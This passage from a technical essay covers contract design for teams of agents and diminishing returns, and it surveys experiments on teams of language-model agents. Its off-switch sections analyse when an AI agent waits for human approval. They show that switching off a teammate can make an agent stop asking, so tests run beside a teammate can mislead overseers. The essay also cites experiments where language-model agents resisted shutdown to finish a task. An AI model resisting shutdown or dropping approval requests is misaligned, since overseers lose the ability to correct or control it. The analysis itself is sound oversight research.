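The second worker raises total welfare by 0.2, but the agents receive all of it. If effort cost between 0.05 and 0.25, the second worker would still raise welfare, but the principal would earn more by hiring only one agent. Dütting and colleagues use the same probabilities with a cost of 0.25, at which two workers would each need the entire reward.

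When one of the two workers leaves, the other's marginal value doubles, so it will work for half its previous share. If the contract stays at 20 percent, the remaining worker keeps working and earns 0.05 after its cost, while the principal earns 0.4. If the principal can cut the share to 10 percent, the principal earns 0.45 again.

### Free-riding

Suppose the principal offers each agent 15 percent. If its teammate is idle, working raises an agent's expected pay by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, which is more than the cost of 0.05. If its teammate works, working raises its expected pay by only 0.0375, which is less than the cost. So if each agent settles on one choice, exactly one of them works. The idle agent earns 0.075, three times the 0.025 that the worker keeps after its cost.

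The idle agent is free-riding, benefiting from the others' work without contributing. If the worker leaves, the free-rider starts to work and the probability of success stays at 0.5. If the free-rider leaves, the worker keeps working as before.

Efforts are strategic substitutes if one agent's work reduces what another gains by working, and strategic complements if it increases that gain. Under a shared reward, an agent gains its share times its marginal value, so submodularity can make efforts strategic substitutes but never strategic complements. The two keyholders' efforts are strategic complements. If opening the lock is worth 1 and working reduces an agent's payoff by 0.05, each will work for a 5 percent share as long as the other works. If one leaves, the other won't work for any share, because it can't open the lock alone.

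The condition also shows why motivating backups with a shared reward is expensive. In the earlier example of three independent detectors that each notice 90 percent of events, the third adds only 0.009. If noticing an event is worth 1 and running a detector costs 0.001, each detector needs 11 percent of the reward, so all three need a third of it. After one fails, each of the other two adds 0.09 and needs only 1.1 percent. A principal who can check that the backups are running would spend much less by paying their costs directly.

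### When one departure changes several agents' behaviour

A departure from a team of two can only encourage the remaining agent to work, but in a larger team it can lead a free-rider to start working, which can discourage another agent.

Suppose drones A, B and C each decide whether to fly. Flying lowers a drone's own utility by 0.3, and each drone receives 20 percent of the team utility whether or not it flies. A drone therefore flies only if it adds at least 1.5 sites. In the only equilibrium, A and C fly, adding 4 and 2 sites, and B stays on the ground because it would add nothing.

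Suppose A drops out. B would add 2 sites to those C watches, so B takes off. B also watches site 5, so C now adds only site 6 and lands. B then adds 3 sites and keeps flying. This is the only equilibrium without A, and it is worth 3.

A and C share no site, yet A's departure makes C stop working. Under submodularity, a departure never directly reduces anyone's incentive to work, but some agents may still stop working once others have adjusted. To predict what happens, the designer has to find the new equilibrium.

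### Idle teammates can cost the principal money

So far we have assumed that idle agents contribute nothing. In *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2009) study agents who sometimes succeed without trying. They find that a principal can gain by removing an unpaid agent, even though the project becomes less likely to succeed.

In their example, each of two agents succeeds with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The team succeeds if at least one agent does. Team success is worth 4 to the principal, and effort costs an agent 1. The principal pays only one agent to work.

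| | Idle agent stays | Idle agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Success if the paid agent works | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Success if it doesn't | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Paid agent's marginal value | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Payment needed on success | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Principal's earnings | 1.61 | 1.87 |

The idle agent's lucky successes make the paid agent's work less important, so the paid agent requires a larger payment. Removing the idle agent lowers the chance of success by four percentage points, but the principal saves more in pay than that loss is worth.

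This holds only if the project is worth between about 3 and 10.4. Above that, the extra chance of success outweighs the saving. Babaioff and colleagues put the upper limit at 118.75, but by their own figures, the principal earns more with the idle agent (15.05) than without it (14.67) when the project is worth only 20.

Free-riding can also make it better to divide a team. Suppose a product has two parts and two workers can make each part, with the same chances and costs as before. In a pooled team, any good first part can go with any good second part. In a divided team, each worker has a fixed partner, and at least one pair must succeed at both parts. The pooled team is more likely to succeed if the workers' efforts are the same in both teams. But if success is worth 110, the principal earns about 74 from the pooled team and 75.6 from the divided one. This is because it's best to pay only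 one worker for each part in the pooled team, which gives a 71 percent chance of success, but all four workers in the divided team, which gives 87 percent.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that removing an unpaid agent never helps if each agent's marginal value rises or stays the same when others work harder. This is true, for example, of a project that succeeds only if every agent does. For every other rule that determines the project's success from the agents' individual successes, they show that removal helps for some probabilities of individual success, as long as the project depends on more than one agent.

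### Choosing whom to pay

If the principal pays each worker in a team S the smallest share it needs, the principal earns

g(S) = (1 − Σᵢ cᵢ / f(i | S without i)) · f(S), with the sum running over the agents in S.

Even when f is submodular, g need not be submodular or even monotone. In the first example, with a cost of 0.25, g is 0.25 if one agent works and −0.75 if both do. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025), no efficient method can always find the best team unless P = NP, even when f is additive.

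Dütting and colleagues give a test for whether a team is affordable. If f is submodular and every worker's marginal value is at least √(2cᵢ f(S)), the workers together need at most half the reward. Squaring the condition and rearranging shows that each worker's share is at most its marginal value divided by 2f(S). Under submodularity, the marginal values add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most one half.

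With two agents and a cost of 0.05, the test requires a marginal value of 0.274. Each agent's marginal value is only 0.25, so the team fails, even though it needs only 40 percent of the reward. With a cost of 0.04, the required value falls to 0.245 and the team passes. A team that passes is guaranteed to be affordable, but one that fails may be affordable too.

Dütting and colleagues use this test in the first efficient method that always earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible amount when f is submodular. A simplified version of their proof gives a fraction of 1/128. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee to 1/2.311, or about 43 percent. Feldman reports that no efficient method can guarantee any constant fraction for supermodular teams, again unless P = NP.

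The 2026 paper is mainly about a principal who knows more than the agents about how difficult the project is. Withholding this information can reduce the payments needed to motivate the agents. But if f is submodular, a principal who reveals everything can still earn at least three quarters of what the best combination of secrecy and payments would earn.

The proof starts with the team that the principal would hire without revealing anything, then dismisses some of the agents who turn out to add little in the actual situation. It relies on the fact that a dismissal never raises the payment needed to motivate the remaining agents. Suppose an agent's actual marginal value is a fraction t of its expected marginal value. Keeping this agent with probability t and dismissing it otherwise loses at most t(1 − t) of the expected marginal value, which is never more than a quarter. If agents complement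 each other, a dismissal can ruin the project, and Dütting and colleagues construct a case with two agents in which full disclosure leaves the principal with nothing.

### Contracts that work in every equilibrium

The smallest shares that can make a team work may not be enough in practice. At exactly 20 percent each, the two agents in the first example are indifferent about working when the other works. It is therefore also an equilibrium for only one to work, in which case the principal earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.45. At 21 percent, each agent gains by working whatever the other does, so the principal earns 0.435 and avoids the risk that only one agent works.

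Agents may also choose at random whether to work. If each receives 15 percent, one equilibrium is for both to work two thirds of the time. The project then succeeds with probability 0.56, compared with 0.5 if one always works and the other never does. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014) show in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* that the principal can sometimes earn more when agents choose at random than under any contract where their choices are fixed. With two agents, this can at most double the principal's earnings. But such equilibria are fragile, because an agent that chooses at random is indifferent between working and not working.

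In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) show how much these complications can matter. Their results cover coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents make random and possibly coordinated choices, and no agent would do better on average by committing to one fixed action. Agents who learn until they have no regret reach such equilibria.

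The first result confirms a conjecture by Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan that, for submodular utilities, the best such pattern earns the principal at most a constant factor more than the best contract with fixed choices. This bound fails for subadditive utilities, where the factor can grow with the square root of the number of agents.

The second result is more useful to a designer. Given a contract under which a team S works, the principal can change the shares so that every coarse correlated equilibrium yields at least a constant fraction of the original amount. The main step is to multiply all the shares by a factor λ greater than 1.

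A short argument shows why this works when agents settle on fixed choices. Let E be the set of agents who work under the larger shares. Suppose an agent in S is now idle. Its marginal value to E must be at most cᵢ/(λαᵢ), or it would work. Under the original contract, its marginal value to the rest of S was at least cᵢ/αᵢ. So the idle agent would now add at most 1/λ of what it added before. Summing over all such agents and using submodularity gives f(S) ≤ f(E) + f(S)/λ, and therefore

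f(E) ≥ (1 − 1/λ) · f(S).

Doubling the shares thus preserves at least half the original probability of success. For coarse correlated equilibria, Dütting and colleagues prove a guarantee half as large, or a quarter when the shares double, after adding a tiny amount to each share. If the original shares add up to more than one half, doubling them would cost more than the project earns, so the full theorem needs further steps. The results guarantee that the principal's earnings won't fall drastically, but the proven fractions are too small to predict what a particular team will earn.

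### When an agent waits for human approval

An agent's marginal value can also affect whether it defers to a human. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which has an unknown utility u for the human.
- It can wait for the human, who either approves the action or switches the agent off.
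- It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The human approves the action when u is positive and prevents it when u is negative, so the agent gets max(u, 0) on average. This is at least as high as both 0 and the average of u.

A human who makes mistakes is less useful to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, the human approves an action with probability

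e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove exactly when an agent waits if its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It waits if

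|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent acts without asking if μ is above this range and switches itself off if μ is below it. With σ = β = 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent with half as much uncertainty waits only when μ is between −0.125 and 0.125.

The upper limit is the value of μ at which waiting and acting have equal expected utility. The expected utility of waiting minus that of acting is the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/β)), which can be written as −e^(−u/(2β)) times u/(e^(u/(2β)) + e^(−u/(2β))). Multiplying a normal density by e^(−u/(2β)) shifts its mean down by σ²/(2β), apart from a constant factor. The remaining fraction has opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero exactly when the shifted mean is zero, at μ = σ²/(2β). The lower limit follows by symmetry.

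### Two agents and one human

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to two agents who choose at the same time. The utility is u₁ if only agent 1 acts, u₂ if only agent 2 acts, and some function of u₁ and u₂ if both act. If both wait, the human decides whether to let both, one or neither act, and is more likely to choose options with higher utility.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets humans oversee it and switch it off. Here, an agent is individually corrigible if it waits when its teammate is off. The two agents are corrigible as a group if it is an equilibrium for both to wait and if, in every pure equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

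If the joint utility is additive, u₁ + u₂, individual corrigibility is enough, and two agents that would each wait alone also wait together. Whatever the teammate does, its contribution is the same for all three of an agent's options, so it cancels when the agent compares them. The proof works for any beliefs with finite averages and extends to any number of agents.

For other joint utilities, Agrawal and colleagues prove a marginal contribution principle. Suppose agent 2 acts. If agent 1 waits, the human chooses between the joint utility and u₂. Subtracting u₂ from both options turns this into a choice between

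z = joint utility − u₂

and 0, which is the game for one agent again. So agent 1 waits exactly when it would wait alone with an action worth z. In the terms used here, z is its marginal value to a teammate that acts.

In the paper's example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the joint utility is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The human's β is also 1. Agent 1 expects the following utilities.

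| Agent 1's choice | If campaign 2 runs | If agent 2 scraps campaign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch campaign 1 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Wait for approval | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| Scrap campaign 1 | −0.48 | 0 |

Agent 1 prefers to wait if campaign 2 is off, but to launch if campaign 2 is running. If it waited, the human might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the only pure equilibrium is for both to launch without approval.

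The marginal contribution principle gives the same result. Agent 1's marginal value is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. If u₁ and u₂ are independent, the agent waits only if the absolute value of the mean is at most 0.16. Sharing a budget with the other campaign reduces the mean a little and the variance much more.

### What overlap does to deference

The principle can be applied to overlapping agents. The examples below do not come from Agrawal and colleagues, who analyze two agents and don't study submodularity as such.

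Suppose the joint utility is u₁ + u₂ − 0.2, so the agents always duplicate 0.2 of each other's value. Let σ = β = 1, and let the teammate act without asking. An agent's marginal value alongside this teammate has a mean of μ − 0.2, so the agent waits if μ is between −0.3 and 0.7. If the teammate is switched off, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Agent's own mean μ | Beside an acting teammate | After the teammate is off |
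|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Mean 0.4: waits | Mean 0.6: acts without asking |
| 0.3 | Mean 0.1: waits | Mean 0.3: waits |
| −0.4 | Mean −0.6: switches itself off | Mean −0.4: waits |

Losing the teammate raises an agent's mean by the pair overlap of 0.2, which moves some agents from waiting to acting and others from off to waiting. With a larger overlap, an agent can go straight from off to acting. For example, if the overlap is 1.2, an agent with a mean of 0.6 switches itself off while the teammate is present but acts without asking once the teammate is gone.

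The first row matters most for oversight. A human who switches off one agent may cause the other to stop asking for approval. A designer who tests the agent only beside its teammate would see it wait for approval, and could wrongly conclude that it would also wait when working alone.

Complementary agents can behave in the opposite way. Agrawal and colleagues consider an agent with a mean of 0.4 whose action is worth an extra 0.15 if its teammate also acts. The agent waits when it is alone, but when its teammate acts, its mean rises to 0.55 and it acts without asking.

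But the direction can also change for agents that overlap, if the overlap is a proportion of the agent's value instead of a fixed amount. Suppose agent 1's action is worth only 40 percent as much when its teammate acts, so the joint utility is 0.4u₁ + u₂. The standard deviation of agent 1's marginal value also falls to 40 percent, and its variance to 16 percent. Beside the teammate, agent 1 waits only if |0.4μ| ≤ 0.08, that is, if μ is between −0.2 and 0.2. If μ is 0.3, agent 1 therefore acts without asking beside its teammate, but waits after the teammate is off.

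This happens because the human in the model makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so asking for approval is less useful when the teammate already does most of the team's work. To predict how an agent will behave, a designer therefore needs to know how the teammate affects both the mean and the uncertainty of the agent's marginal value, not just that the average overlap is positive.

The simple rule also applies only when the teammate acts or is off. If the teammate is waiting too, the human may or may not let it act, so the agent has to consider both possibilities.

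### Evidence and a possible test

The results on deference come from proofs and computed equilibria. Agrawal and colleagues know of only one earlier theoretical study of the problem with several agents, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025). In that study, two agents are unsure which of two games they are playing, and each can choose one of two actions or let a human choose. The presence of a second agent can reverse the effect of human error. If the agents might be in a game where each one's best choice depends on the other's, an agent can become more likely to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational.

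Agrawal and colleagues also cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown in order to finish a task. Those agents worked alone, so the experiments can't show how an agent's deference changes when a teammate leaves.

A direct test would give an agent the same tasks with its teammate acting and with its teammate switched off, and record how often the agent asks for approval. The designer would measure the pair overlap separately and include some tasks on which the agents don't overlap, where the additive theorem predicts no change in how often the agent asks. If the agent asks about half the time, detecting a difference of ten percentage points at two standard errors requires about 200 independent runs in each condition.

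The same design could test the prediction about effort if each agent receives a share of the team's reward and loses a known amount of reward for working. The designer would vary the share to find the lowest one at which the agent works, both with and without its teammate. In the first example, that share should fall from 20 percent with the teammate to 10 percent without it.

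## Do teams of language-model agents show diminishing returns?

If several language-model agents answer the same question separately, the quality of the best answer among them is monotone and submodular. The quality of the team's final answer may be neither, because a judge can pick the wrong answer and agents that talk to each other can mislead each other. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, replacing one agent with a team raised scores by up to 81 percent on some tasks and lowered them by up to 70 percent on others.

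A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, decides what to do next. Newer models outperform most of those in these experiments, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

### The best answer and the delivered answer

Call the expected quality of the best answer the produced quality, and the expected quality of the answer that the team hands over the delivered quality. Produced quality is the contest model from the first section. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, relate it to the delivered quality Q by

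Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M,

where O is the produced quality, M is the average quality of the members' answers, and s is the quality of the selector. A selector that always picks the best answer has s = 1, and one that picks at random has s = 0. For any single team, the formula merely defines s. The real assumption is that s stays the same when the team changes.

The earlier pair has a steady agent that always scores 6 and an erratic one that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their produced quality O is 8 and their average M is 5.5, so they deliver 5.5 + 2.5s. The steady agent alone delivers 6, so adding the erratic agent helps only if s is above 0.2. In general, a mixed team beats a strong agent of quality μ only if s exceeds (μ − M)/(O − M).

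Delivered quality can also fail to be submodular. Suppose one agent always scores 6 and two others always score 0. The strong agent delivers 6 alone, 3 + 3s with one weak teammate and 2 + 4s with both. Beside the strong agent, the weak agents' pair overlap is

2(3 + 3s) − (2 + 4s) − 6 = −2(1 − s),

which is negative unless the selector is perfect. The first weak agent does more damage than the second, like the first noisy neighbour at a recording.

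Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three agents on 42 open-ended tasks, including debugging, poetry and medical ethics. In some teams, a panel of three other models picked the best answer. In others, the agents voted, or another model combined the three answers into one. Judges then compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than that single answer.

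| Team | How the team reached its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model blends | 0.179 | 0.312 |

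The last column is more trustworthy because it uses independent judges, whereas the original judges were also the panel that picked the answers. There, the panel's advantage over voting, with the same team, shrinks from 31 to about 10 percentage points. A varied team still beat a single model only when a panel picked the answer, and blending did worse than using a single model. In a smaller pilot, the researchers estimated that a selector must close about 57 percent of the gap between the average and the best answer before a varied team is worth using.

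The independent judges could not tell the answers of the three Opus copies from the single Opus answer. This is the result expected from diminishing returns when the agents are exact duplicates, although the judges may also have missed real differences. One judge, which the table leaves out, called 99.6 percent of all comparisons a tie.

Surprisingly, the team with Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, did best. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. If so, s depends on who is on the team, and a weak member can raise the delivered value of the others. But Haiku took GPT-5.4's place, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding Haiku from that of removing GPT-5.4. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. Since every team had three agents, the experiment doesn't show how much a second or third member adds.

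### When a pair does worse than its stronger member

When agents have to talk to each other, the quality of their work can drop before any answer is chosen. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 puzzles that most could solve alone. To test pairs, they gave each agent about half of the information in a puzzle and let the two exchange messages until they agreed on an answer or reached 50 exchanges. They ran each puzzle 50 times per model and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

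| Who solves the puzzle | Spatial | Relational | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves separately | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

The spatial puzzles are mostly mazes, the relational ones involve graphs and family trees, and the constraint puzzles include schedules and seating plans. A single agent that had to merge the two halves lost little performance. At least 80 percent of the pairs' loss came from having to coordinate. Stronger models lost less, and on the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent.

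In the failed conversations, agents often invented facts, left out questions they should have asked their partner, or gave answers that nobody rechecked. Instructions aimed at these mistakes recovered about 38 percent of the loss, even though the conversations took fewer turns. Some of the loss therefore depends on how the designer organizes the team.

GPT-5 alone scored 0.994 on the full set of puzzles. When it shared them with GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model, the pair scored 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which agent spoke first. Adding the weaker model thus lowered the utility by at least 0.238, so the utility isn't monotone.

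A team's utility can still be submodular when adding an agent lowers it. With f(∅) = 0, the utility of a team of two is submodular if the pair produces no more than the sum of what the agents produce alone. Any pair that does worse than its stronger member satisfies this condition. But most of the guarantees in the earlier sections also require monotonicity. The proof for greedy assignment, for example, begins by assuming that adding the greedy choices to the best plan doesn't make it worse.

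A designer could restore monotonicity by letting the strongest agent work alone whenever the team would do worse. The designer would need to know when that is the case. Choosing between ways of working can also break submodularity, as in the earlier example of a team that must commit to one of two jobs.

The result also depends on what an agent working alone can see. Sun and colleagues compare a pair with a single agent that sees the whole puzzle. If each agent instead had only its own half of the information, as two departments with separate records might, neither half would be enough to determine the answer. In a hypothetical case where each agent scores 0.2 with its own half and the pair scores 0.7, the pair overlap would be 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the agents would be complements. Before testing for diminishing returns, the designer has to decide whether removing an agent also removes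 its information.

One part of the study allows a cleaner test, because every team in it has two agents with half the puzzle each. If the starting team is two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and replacing either copy with a stronger model counts as an upgrade, then the team's score is a function of the set of upgrades. Sun and colleagues report the scores for all four possible sets for each of three stronger models. The overlaps in the last column are calculated from these scores.

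| Stronger model | No upgrade | First agent | Second agent | Both | Pair overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.352 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.869 | 0.242 |
| GPT-5 | 0.352 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.932 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.352 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.802 | 0.292 |

All three overlaps are positive. The first upgrade adds between 0.35 and 0.40, and the second adds between 0.07 and 0.23. Each value is an average over about 1,600 runs, so by the noise calculation from the section on testing, the standard error of an overlap is at most about 0.025. Other puzzles could give different results, but on these puzzles the upgrades are clearly monotone and submodular. One strong agent can do much of the reasoning for both, so upgrading the second adds less.

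### Gains and losses by type of task

The puzzles were easy for a strong agent, so a partner had little to add. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used harder tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. They compared a single agent with teams of up to four on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

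The table shows two of the paper's four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the work and checks it. The percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% |
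| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3 percent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while others look at news and operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps that depend on each other. When a team divided these steps, one agent looked up a recipe that was instantly available, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

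The large gain in finance is consistent with diminishing returns, because the centralized team scored 0.631, less than twice the single-agent score (0.698). The losses on PlanCraft don't prove diminishing returns, since the first extra agent may cause most of the loss.

A more basic reason these results don't settle the question is that Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget of steps, so each member of a larger team had fewer steps. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it doesn't measure marginal value as defined here, which is what an agent adds while the others keep doing what they were doing.

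Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The pattern is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the threshold is imprecise. It is the ratio of two regression coefficients, one of which, the effect of the number of agents, isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The benchmarks also fit the rule poorly. The single agent scored below 45 percent on three of them, but a centralized team gained much only on the finance benchmark. On WorkBench, where the single agent scored 63 percent, a team whose members discussed the task with each other gained 5.6 percent.

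The regression picks the best kind of team in 87 percent of held-out cases. It predicts scores less well, explaining about 37 percent of the variation. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate add little.

### Agents that fail on the same questions

When agents answer separately and each answer is either right or wrong, the produced quality is the share of questions that at least one agent gets right. This is coverage, with questions in place of sites. The pair overlap of two agents is the share of questions that both get right and no other team member does.

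For example, suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they both fail on about 90 questions, so at least one is right on 910. If they both fail on 200, at least one is right on only 800, and their overlap (the share of questions both answer correctly) rises from 0.49 to 0.60. Correlated errors make a team less useful, but its utility is still submodular. They also limit how well the team can do, as a common failure does for detectors, because adding agents doesn't help with questions that all of them get wrong.

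Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, used such correlations to choose teams of three from 11 small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they counted how often both models were right (a), both were wrong (d), or only one was right (b and c), and computed Yule's Q:

(ad − bc)/(ad + bc).

This value is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if one model's errors include all of the other's. In the example above, 200 shared failures give a value of about 0.85. Teng and colleagues also measured how differently the models spread their confidence over the possible answers. Their selection score is the models' average accuracy plus small bonuses for both kinds of difference.

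| Team of three | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Best single model, sampled three times | 71.94% |
| Three random models | 71.94% |
| Three most accurate models | 74.72% |
| Accuracy plus differences | 75.52% |

A majority vote combined the single model's three answers, while a trained rule combined the other teams' answers. Selecting by the new score gave the same team as selecting by accuracy alone on four of the seven benchmarks. On the other three, it gained 1.87 percentage points on average. On six further benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.31 points.

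Considering the differences between models when choosing a team therefore helps only slightly. However, the strongest models tended to be the most similar, so a team picked by accuracy alone contains avoidable duplication. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and teams of three, so it doesn't show how quickly returns diminish.

With 11 candidate models, a designer may not need a separate measure of diversity. There are only 165 possible teams of three, and once each model has answered the development questions, the designer can evaluate every team without further model calls. Evaluating whole teams also captures patterns among three models that pairwise correlations miss.

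In a study of human preferences that Maryanskyy and colleagues cite, people judged two models' answers equally good 34.9 percent of the time when the models came from the same family and 28.8 percent when they came from different families. This suggests some similarity within families, but two answers can be equally good without sharing any errors. Mixing model families is therefore a poor substitute for counting the failures that models share on the designer's own tasks.

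### The code checkers and what removal can show

The code checkers from the section on testing are conventional programs, but they were built to review code written by language models. Their average gains don't establish diminishing returns, because larger teams more often include the best checker.

Rajan extrapolates from these averages that a fifth checker would add less than 10 percentage points, and concludes that four is close to the best number. But the correctness and performance checkers together were right on 79.3 percent of the samples. Adding the style checker left this figure unchanged, and then adding the security checker lowered it to 72.4 percent.

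The experiment also shows that a team can lose what a member has found. The correctness checker alone caught 19 of 24 bugs. When the security checker was added, the team caught 17, with the same number of false alarms. The likely cause is the rule that combines the reports, which gives the security checker the most weight although it caught only one bug by itself.

Accuracy is a questionable measure of the team's utility here, because 24 of the 29 samples contain bugs. Rejecting every sample would have been right 24 times, one more than the best of the 15 teams. A utility that weights missed bugs and false alarms by the harm each does could rank the teams differently.

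Removing one checker at a time from the full team gives the following leave-one-out values.

| Checker removed | Correct verdicts without it | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – |
| Correctness | 7 | 14 |
| Performance | 20 | 1 |
| Style | 21 | 0 |
| Security | 23 | −2 |

These values show that the team needs the correctness checker and does better without the security checker. They can't show whether returns diminish, because that depends on how one member's value changes when another is absent. Lu and colleagues found that removing language-model agents one at a time identified bottleneck agents well. But bottlenecks aren't evidence of diminishing returns, since a team whose agents complement each other has them too. For example, if a lock needs two keyholders, losing either one keeps it shut.

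Testing for diminishing returns requires removing two agents together as well as each one separately. Removing both also shows whether they looked dispensable in leave-one-out tests only because each backs up the other.

### Which tasks fit, and what to measure first

Diminishing returns are a safe assumption when agents make separate attempts and a reliable check identifies the best one, for example when a program must pass a complete set of tests. They are also plausible when agents search different sources and the team is scored on how much they find together, as long as no conclusion requires combining several findings.

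The assumption of diminishing returns is risky when each agent holds information that the others need or performs a necessary step in the same process. For example, a planner and a programmer may each be useless without the other. The assumption is also unreliable for the delivered quality of teams that vote, blend their answers or use a weak judge, even if their produced quality is submodular.

A designer should first run one agent with the team's whole budget. If the team can't beat this, its internal structure hardly matters. The designer should then have the agents work separately on the same tasks and record every agent's answer as well as the one the team delivers. If the agents don't influence each other, this single set of runs gives the produced quality of every possible team of these agents. To get the delivered quality, the designer only has to run the selector again on each team's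 answers.

Suppose three agents solve 120, 110 and 90 of 200 tasks, 160 of the tasks are solved by at least one agent, and the team's selector delivers 124 correct answers. One agent with the whole budget solves 130. The three agents average about 107, so the selector captures (124 − 107)/(160 − 107), or roughly a third, of the possible gain. Adding a fourth agent that solves 100 tasks, 10 of them new, would raise the delivered total only to about 126 with an equally good selector. A selector that captured half of the gain would raise the total to 133 with the original three agents.

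If the agents exchange messages, the designer has to run the smaller teams separately, because removing one agent changes what the others do. A sensible first step is to measure the pair overlap of two agents that seem likely to depend on each other. If the overlap is clearly negative, the designer should judge the two as a unit. If adding one of them lowers the score, the designer should change how the team works before adding more members.
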